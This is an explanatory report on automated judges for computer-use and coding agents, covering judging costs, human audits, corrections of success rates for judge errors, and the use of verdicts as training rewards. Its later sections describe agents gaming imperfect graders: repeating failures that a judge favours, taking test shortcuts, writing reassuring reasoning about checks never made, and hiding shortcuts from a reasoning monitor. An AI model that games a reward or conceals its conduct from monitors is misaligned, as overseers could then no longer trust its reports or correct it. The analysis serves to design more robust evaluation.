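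A transcript judge isn't always cheaper than one with tools. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 models to label every step of long desktop runs, sending each full recording in one request. For 305 tasks, the largest model cost $250 at its highest reasoning setting, or 82 cents per task. Turning reasoning off lowered the total only to $189, because most of the cost came from reading screenshots. The smallest model cost $15 at its highest setting, or 5 cents per task. The tasks and prices differ from AgentHorizon's, but the cost of reading screenshots shows how a judge that opens only a dozen could cost less than one that reads them all.

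Judging with a general-purpose coding harness can also be expensive. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared several judges of computer-use runs on the same 43 cases and at the same token prices. A judge running in Codex cost about a hundred times as much as SeekJudge, which divides the work between one agent that seeks evidence and another that analyses it.

Some evaluations also include the cost of a simulated user. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the simulated customer and the judge together cost 59 cents per trial, and the judge used only about a quarter of their combined tokens. The shopping agent used a median of about 146,000 tokens on general shopping trials. Its mean over all trials was 417,000 because a few grocery baskets took many rounds, so a budget based on a typical run would be too small.

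### How long does a person take?

Human reviewers spent 212.5 hours on AgentHorizon's 850 failures, or 15 minutes per failure. At $60 an hour, each review would cost $15, and using GPT-5.5 at 40 cents per review would save 97%. At $15 an hour, a human review would cost $3.75 and the saving would be 89%.

Fifteen minutes is probably too little for an ordinary review. The recordings lasted almost 12 minutes on average, and the reviewers were mostly confirming failures that the researchers had created deliberately. The same recordings went through two other rounds of review, which took 1.7 and 1.2 hours per recording. Those rounds probably covered more than the verdict, such as the quality of the recording. All three rounds took 3.15 hours per recording, which would cost $189 at $60 an hour.

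Labelling every step takes far longer. For OSWorld-Pro, annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task and more than 5,000 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that would cost over $300,000, compared with $250 for the most expensive model judge. The judge was nearly as accurate as people at deciding whether the agent had completed each subgoal (94.1%, compared with 95.6%). But it was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. Its F1 on that question, averaged over both answers, was 61.9, compared with 91.6 for people. A developer could save money by using the judge to label completion, but would still need people to label feasibility.

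### Keeping or rebuilding the environment

The costs for OS-Harm and AgentHorizon are for judges that read recordings, so they don't include the cost of running a live machine. None of these studies reports the cost of keeping or rebuilding the environment for a judge that inspects it directly.

A rough calculation suggests that keeping a virtual machine on until the judge starts can cost more than running it during the inspection. Suppose the machine costs 20 cents an hour. Using it for 148 seconds adds less than a cent, which is almost a quarter of what the DeepSeek state judge spent on tokens. If the machine stays on for a day before the judge starts, that adds $4.80, more than 100 times the token cost. A snapshot avoids most of this cost.

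Replaying the agent's actions also uses little machine time. If a run has 100 actions that take three seconds each, the replay takes five minutes and costs about 2 cents. Making the replay reliable is the expensive part, because it takes engineers' time. But a person who checks the final state needs the same environment, so not all of this is an extra cost of using a judge.

A developer can also reduce the delay by running the judge while the agent is still working. In *SeekJudge*, overhead took up 18.3 seconds of each 58.5-second round of interaction when judging began after the run. Running the judge alongside the agent cut that overhead to 7.9 seconds.

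### The human work that remains

Few developers should accept every verdict unchecked, given the error rates of current judges. If people audit a share q of the runs, the cost per run is

C = c_J + q × c_H

where c_J is the cost of the judge and c_H is the cost of a human review. Compared with having people review everything, the saving is

1 − q − c_J ÷ c_H

so it can never be more than 1 − q. The table assumes that the judge costs 40 cents and a human review costs $15.

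| Share audited | Cost per run | Saving | Human share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.40 | 97% | 0% |
| 5% | $1.15 | 92% | 65% |
| 10% | $1.90 | 87% | 79% |
| 25% | $4.15 | 72% | 90% |

With a 10% audit, switching to a judge that costs 4 cents per run would reduce the total cost per run from $1.90 to $1.54. Keeping the original judge but halving the audit to 5% would reduce it to $1.15. An accurate judge that needs less checking is therefore often better value than a cheaper one.

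Runs that the judge can't decide also add to the human work. VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld runs. If people reviewed all of those, the saving would be at most 78%, and probably less, because such runs are likely to take longer to review. One-off work, such as writing rubrics and testing the judge, also adds to the cost but matters less as the number of runs grows.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

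An audit can also correct the agent's reported success rate. Let p be the true success rate and j the share of runs that the judge passes. The judge passes the successes it recognises and the failures it wrongly accepts, so

j = p × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − p) × false acceptance

Solving for p gives

p = (j − false acceptance) ÷ (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

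On AgentHorizon's hard split, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 10% of failures and wrongly rejected 28.2% of successes. If a judge with these error rates passes 40% of an agent's runs, the true success rate is (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.282 − 0.10), or about 48.5%.

| Judged success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 16.2% |
| 40% | 48.5% |
| 60% | 80.9% |

This judge overstates the success rate of agents that succeed less than 26% of the time and understates it for better agents. It also makes differences between agents look smaller. If it passes 40% of one agent's runs and 45% of another's, correcting for its errors widens the gap from 5 points to 8.

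#### When the correction fails

The correction is useless if the judge does little better than guessing. Its denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which approaches zero as balanced accuracy approaches 50%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same recordings, the denominator is 0.043, so a one-point error in the judged rate would change the corrected rate by 23 points. For Gemma 4 31B, the denominator is negative, so a higher judged rate would produce a lower corrected rate.

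The error rates also have to apply to the runs being judged. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 12 points higher on AgentHorizon's easier recordings than on its hard ones, so using the hard-split error rates on ordinary runs would probably overcorrect. A mismatch sometimes produces an impossible result. With the error rates above, for example, a judged success rate of 5% would give a corrected rate of −8%.

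Error rates can differ between agents too. In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge ranked two agents in the opposite order from the human experts. A judge that was better than guessing could not have reversed the order if its error rates had been the same for both agents. Developers comparing agents should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each one. The correction also cannot remove mistakes in the human labels used to measure those errors.

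#### How much is the judge worth?

Even with the right kind of runs, a small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the judge passes 400 of 1,000 runs and people audit a random 100 of the 1,000. If the true success rate is 48.5%, the audit will contain about 49 successes and 51 failures. Correcting the judge's pass rate with error rates estimated from so few runs gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. Using the human verdicts on those 100 runs alone would give a margin of only 10 points.

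With a random audit of the same runs, there is a better method:

p = j × a + (1 − j) × b

Here a is the share of the judge's passes that people confirm, and b is the share of its rejections that people overturn. With the error rates above, a is about 87% and b about 23%, which again gives a success rate of about 49%. The margin is now 8 points. This method requires people to audit some of the judge's rejections, because checking only its passes would not reveal false rejections.

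Without the judge, people would need to review about 155 runs to get the same margin, so the judge replaces about 55 reviews. At $15 each, those reviews would cost $825, compared with $400 for judging all 1,000 runs. At $3.75 each, they would cost only about $206, and the developer would save money by not using the judge.

The judge saves much more when the developer needs a verdict on every run, for example to find out which tasks an agent fails. At $15 per review, human review of all 1,000 runs would cost $15,000. The judge plus the audit of 100 runs would cost $1,900, although some of the 900 unaudited verdicts would still be wrong.

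## Can its verdicts serve as a reward for training agents?

Agents have improved after training on the verdicts of automated judges, including judges that operate or inspect what the agents built. But few experiments show how much of the improvement comes from the judge. In the clearest comparison, selecting runs with a tool-using judge accounted for about two of the twelve points an agent gained. A judge's errors also do more harm in training than in ordinary evaluation, because the agent learns to produce whatever the judge passes, including any kind of failure the judge tends to accept.

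### Two ways to train on verdicts

A developer can use the judge's verdicts to choose training examples. The agent or a stronger model attempts many tasks, the judge picks out the good runs, and the developer trains the agent to imitate them. Researchers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. False acceptances do more damage than false rejections because they teach the agent to imitate bad work, while a false rejection only discards a good run.

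The judge's precision, which determines how many of the examples are bad, depends on how often the attempts succeed. If p is the success rate, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts, precision is

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

On AgentHorizon's hard recordings, GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 72% of successful runs (a = 0.72) and 10% of failed ones (b = 0.10). With these rates, it is least reliable as a filter on the hardest tasks, where the fewest attempts succeed. If 30% of attempts succeed, 76% of the runs it accepts are good. If only 5% succeed, 27% are good, so the agent would train mostly on failed runs.

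The other use is reinforcement learning, in which each verdict becomes a reward. The agent keeps attempting tasks as it learns, so the judge has to assess runs that its own earlier verdicts helped to shape. (Here the judge stays fixed while the agent learns. With ARBITER, it was the judge that learned.)

Both computer-use projects described below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward R gets the advantage

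A = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, A is zero for all of them and the agent learns nothing from that task.

### What random errors cost

When verdicts are rewards, an agent's average reward is simply the judge's pass rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for that rate gives

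pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p

With GPT-5.5's error rates, the agent's average reward is 0.10 + 0.62p, where p is its success rate, so a gain of ten percentage points in success rate raises the average reward by about 0.06 instead of 0.10. Random errors therefore weaken the signal but don't change which behaviour is best, because succeeding more often still brings a higher average reward.

Multiplying the reward by a larger number would not restore the signal, because it would amplify the noise equally. The developer needs more runs instead. As a rough guide, the number of runs needed for an equally reliable update grows by a factor of

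q(1 − q) ÷ ((a − b)² × p(1 − p))

where q is the share of runs that the judge passes. For this judge, the factor is about 2.5 when the agent succeeds half the time and 3.9 when it succeeds 10% of the time.

A judge's errors can also lead to different rewards for equally bad attempts. If an agent fails a task eight times, a perfect judge would give every attempt the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing. A judge that accepts 10% of failures will pass at least one of the eight 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and training will then favour any attempt that passed over the others. The effects of random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, but they accumulate if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of failure.

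### When a failure earns more than a success

Suppose the judge accepts one kind of failure 90% of the time, perhaps because the work looks complete in the places the judge usually checks. Training will then favour that failure over a real success, because the failure earns an average reward of 0.90 and the success earns only 0.72.

The judge's error rates before training may not reveal the problem. If 3% of failed runs are of this kind, they add less than three percentage points to the overall false acceptance rate.

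In a simple model, 30% of the agent's runs succeed at first, 2% are the favoured failure and 68% are ordinary failures. The judge accepts 10% of the ordinary failures. In each round, the developer trains the agent on the accepted runs, and the agent's next runs have exactly the same mix as the accepted ones.

| Rounds of training | Runs the judge passes | Runs that really succeed | Favoured failures |
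|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 59% | 72% | 6% |
| 3 | 74% | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| 20 | 87% | 15% | 85% |

For three rounds, training works very well. After that, the judge's pass rate keeps rising while real success collapses, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress. Actual training is less tidy, and an agent may never produce the failure that the judge wrongly passes. But to detect the reversal, the developer needs to check runs by the current version of the agent with a method that doesn't depend on the judge.

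### CUAJudge as the reward

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* trained two small agents on rewards from CUAJudge, its extension of WebJudge. The judge receives selected screenshots, a before-and-after comparison and the agent's actions, and it must cite screenshots and actions for each requirement. But it works through fixed stages and doesn't choose its own checks, so it is closer to a transcript judge with extra evidence than to a judge like VeriCUA. The paper's results show that a model's verdicts can train an agent, but they don't show what the judge would gain from tools.

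The training needed no human data. GPT-5 wrote 256 tasks per round for each application and adjusted their difficulty to the agent's recent results, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini judged the runs. Each round lasted 75 training steps. The researchers measured the results with the benchmarks' own scripts, so an agent couldn't score higher just by satisfying CUAJudge.

| Success rate before and after training on the application | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
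|---|---|---|
| Impress (presentations) | 31.1 → 40.7% | 27.0 → 39.2% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5 → 9.0% | 15.3 → 24.2% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8 → 28.0% | 9.7 → 26.9% |

Training on one application generally didn't make the agents worse at others. When Qwen3-VL-8B trained on five applications one after another, its average success rate across six applications rose from 22.0% to 31.7%.

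Much of the improvement depended on new tasks. On Impress, UI-TARS reached 40.7% after three rounds with new tasks, but only 32.6% after the same number of steps on the first round's tasks. The main ablations changed the tasks, not the judge, so it is unclear how much worse the agents would have done with a less accurate reward.

The researchers checked CUAJudge during training by having people label 96 runs from each of the three rounds. People agreed with the judge on 96.6%, 89.1% and 95.6% of the runs in successive rounds. The judge's overall precision (94.5%) and recall (93.8%) imply that it accepted about 6% of failures, so the slope of the reward was about 0.87.

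The researchers conclude that CUAJudge avoids shortcuts that an agent could exploit. Their test was the right kind because it used runs from the agents in training, but it could easily have missed a rare shortcut. If 1% of the runs in a round exploited the judge, a random sample of 96 would include none of them 38% of the time. A rare shortcut would also have had little time to spread in three rounds.

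### NorthCUA selects examples with a live judge

NorthCUA's developers used the live-workspace evaluator from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* to select examples for the first of three training stages, which drew on more than 100,000 runs and four million actions in graphical interfaces.

The evaluator rates task completion separately from efficiency, side effects and the quality of the agent's process. A developer can therefore exclude a successful run full of unnecessary steps from the training data, or keep one in which the agent recovered from a mistake. The developers also trained the models on records of the evaluator's own inspections, as examples of how to check an outcome.

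After this stage, the smallest NorthCUA model scored 68.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, and the largest scored 75.8%. The public Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes scored 41.8% and 62.2%. These gains of 27 and 14 points don't measure the evaluator's contribution, because the stage also included about 40,000 examples of locating controls on a screen and the Qwen scores come from a separate evaluation. To isolate the evaluator's effect, the developers would have to train on the same number of unselected runs.

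The other two stages used scripts instead of the judge, so their gains are not evidence for it. The second stage used about 3,000 long runs that had passed executable checks, and raised the largest model's score from 75.8% to 85.9%. The third used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks, with rewards computed by scripts, and raised the score to 88.6%.

This division of labour makes sense because a false acceptance adds only one bad run to a large collection when the judge is selecting examples, but an agent rewarded by the judge can learn to repeat whatever caused the mistake.

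### The Qwen team's four verifiers

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team compared four sources of reward for coding agents. They argue that any verifier only approximates what the user wants, and that agents get better at exploiting the difference as they become stronger. A developer would therefore have to keep improving the verifier as the agent improves.

By one account, a verifier should be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user intended, and stay accurate when an agent trains on it, but each common option lacks one of these qualities. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what users want. Model judges can check more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow.

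#### Tests with a monitor for shortcuts

The team's ordinary coding tasks come from changes to real software projects, and the reward is whether the agent's code passes the tests. A tool-using judge first vets each task by exploring the project, running commands, and deciding whether the instruction is clear and the tests match it. In one bad task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required several unrelated features. Reinforcement learning on the vetted tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and gave similar results on the third.

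Even when the tasks have been vetted, an agent can pass the tests illegitimately, for example by finding an existing solution instead of working one out. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that searches each trajectory for known shortcuts and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each interval of training, another agent reviews recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

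The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of runs | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The agent trained without the monitor scores eight points higher than the agent trained with it when only the tests count, but 20 points lower when flagged runs count as failures. Late in its training, its rate of legitimate passes fell sharply while its test results could still look good, much as in the simple model of the favoured failure.

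But the same monitor shaped the training and defined which passes were legitimate, so if the agent learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the run would count as legitimate. Regular reviews make this less likely, but an independent check by people would be better evidence that shortcuts had fallen to about 1%.

#### A judge that operates the finished page

For web pages, the Qwen team began with a judge that reads the source code and looks at screenshots, using a rubric of about 26 items per task. It ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages, and random guessing would get about a third right if ties were allowed. Such a judge may be good enough to rank models, but a reward for training has to judge individual pages correctly.

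When these static judges supplied the reward, agents learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

The team's interactive judge opens the page in a browser. One model reads the page's structure and the rubric, then writes a complete list of clicks, keystrokes and other actions. The browser carries them out and records what happens. A second model scores frames from the recording, with the source code alongside. Planning everything in advance takes less compute than deciding each action in turn, and it avoids errors that build up over many steps. But the judge can't adjust its actions when something unexpected happens, such as a form opening a dialog.

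Agents trained by reinforcement learning with the interactive judge reached higher test scores than agents trained with either of two static judges, and their code did not keep getting longer. The team argues that extra code does not raise the reward because the reward depends on how the page behaves. That is plausible, but the judge still receives the source code and could in principle give longer code a higher score.

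The team also used the interactive judge to select training examples. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus made four attempts at each task, and the team fine-tuned it on the attempts the judge preferred. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human result is better evidence because the interactive judge apparently scores the automated benchmark too. The team did not compare this method with fine-tuning on randomly chosen attempts, so part of the gain may come from more training.

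#### Feedback from users

The third verifier relies on the reactions of the people who asked for the work. A model labelled each user reply in 125,528 conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, according to whether the user seemed satisfied with the assistant's previous turn. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The model only reads the conversation, but many users had tried the code and reported what happened.

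A model trained to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained by ordinary imitation of the same conversations.

Simply leaving out the rejected responses lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Even a response that the user rejected evidently contains useful material, such as sensible steps before the mistake. A developer who selects runs with a strict judge may lose similar material.

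#### An evaluator that inspects the codebase

The fourth verifier is for agents that build a whole software project from a written specification. It turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the project, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The Qwen team compared the verifier's scores with the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four attempts at each.

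The evaluator often made the mistake of judging code by reading it, without running anything. It also sometimes fixed the agent's bugs before grading the work, relied on tests that the agent had written, or explained away a failed test. Successive revisions of its instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%. A further version, with long lists of prohibited commands, lowered the share to 59.6%. With the best instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best attempt on 70.4% of tasks, outperforming three other models.

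Picking the best of a few attempts is easier than judging whether an attempt is good. The attempts that Opus passed, with a score of 8 or above, averaged only 0.62 out of 1 on the original tests.

To find out whether the evaluator's selections were useful, the team trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on different sets of runs.

| Training runs | Number | Training steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
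| None | 0 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 426 | 21.6 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 426 | 23.5 |
| All available runs | 19,050 | 600 | 24.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on any runs at all. Rule-based filters had already removed empty, malformed and timed-out runs, so even the randomly selected runs had passed some quality control. The evaluator added 1.9 points. Training on every run without it scored higher but required more training.

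The 1.9-point difference may also be partly luck. While the model trained on all the runs, its score went from 23.1 to 21.2 and then to 24.8 at successive checkpoints, so stopping at a different checkpoint can change the score by two points. The same in-house model also produced and evaluated the runs, so it may have overlooked mistakes that it tends to make itself.

The team did not use this evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning, which they point out would require different strengths. A filter mainly has to keep bad runs out, while a reward has to rank attempts correctly and give them different scores. An evaluator that gives every attempt a low score may be right about the faults, but the agent would learn almost nothing from it.

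The evidence that verifiers weaken under training therefore comes from unit tests and static judges. The interactive judge did not weaken in the experiment shown, and nobody optimised an agent directly against the codebase evaluator. The team's broader claim that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve is a reasonable warning, but their experiments don't establish it for judges that operate or inspect the finished work.

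### The bill for each training step

Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every run. If each training step uses 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, there are 1,024 runs to judge per step. At the two state judges' prices on OS-Harm, this would cost about $37 with DeepSeek ($0.036 per run) or $519 with GPT-4.1 ($0.507 per run). Over 225 steps, the length of CUAJudge's three rounds, the totals would be about $8,300 and $117,000, not counting any cost for live machines.

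A judge's speed can matter as much as its cost. The DeepSeek judge took 148 seconds per run, so judging 1,024 runs would take 42 hours one at a time, or about 40 minutes with 64 judges in parallel. If training has to wait for the verdicts, the expensive processors that update the agent sit idle.

The CUAJudge researchers avoid some of this waiting by judging each run as soon as it ends, while the system sets up the machines for the next step, which would otherwise take 5 to 10 minutes. They estimate that their infrastructure changes together made training three to five times faster. In NorthCUA's reinforcement learning, finished groups of attempts can update the agent while other attempts are still running, but one long attempt may then contain actions from several versions of the agent, which makes the updates less exact.

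#### Cheaper checks first

A script can reject obvious failures before the judge starts. If 60% of the runs produced no file or a program that wouldn't start, the GPT-4.1 judge would have only 410 left to assess, and the cost per step would fall from $519 to $208. The script should reject only runs that cannot be right. If it rejects a valid alternative, the judge can't correct the mistake, and training will discourage a good solution.

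Choosing suitable tasks also saves money. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts at a task 66% of the time, and under GRPO it then learns nothing from them, even if every verdict is correct. NorthCUA's developers therefore try each task at least five times in advance and keep only those with mixed results.

Another way to reduce the work is to investigate each task once instead of every run. In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), an agent explores a software repository and writes a rubric, and a model then scores later patches against that rubric without running them. With eight attempts at a task, one exploration is enough for all eight verdicts. Like the DevAI judge, the scoring model can miss faults that appear only when the program runs. The agent being trained is also scored against the same rubric on every attempt, so any gap in the rubric will be there each time.

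### Why a grader shouldn't read private reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a grader that reads this reasoning may be influenced by it. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of failed runs when the reasoning is neutral, but 25% when it describes careful checking. An agent can then raise its average reward on failed runs by 0.15 by writing about checks it never made. Training would encourage this reassuring text even if the work got no better.

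A grader that penalizes suspicious reasoning creates a similar problem. If an agent loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Not mentioning it may be easier to learn, in which case the agent would still take the shortcut but its reasoning would no longer reveal it.

SCOUT and EVIDENT discount the agent's reasoning because it can mislead the judge about a single run. The risk is greater in training because the agent gets thousands of chances to learn which wording misleads the judge. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the agent's private reasoning during reinforcement learning.

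Even if the grader can't see the agent's reasoning, rewarding the agent's actions still affects the reasoning that leads to them. The agent can still learn to write a misleading closing message if the grader reads that message. Using the judge to select training examples carries a more direct risk, because the developer may train the agent to reproduce the reasoning in them. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes models trained to imitate text that includes recorded reasoning. If a judge favoured runs with reassuring reasoning, an agent trained this way would learn to write such reasoning.

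Developers can still check the agent's reasoning for misconduct, as long as what they find doesn't affect the reward. For example, a separate monitor could read the reasoning and alert a person. It is safer to base any penalty in the reward on what the agent did. The shortcut monitor in *The Verification Horizon* mostly does this, looking for evidence in the agent's commands, network access and file changes. An agent can't remove that evidence by describing its work differently.
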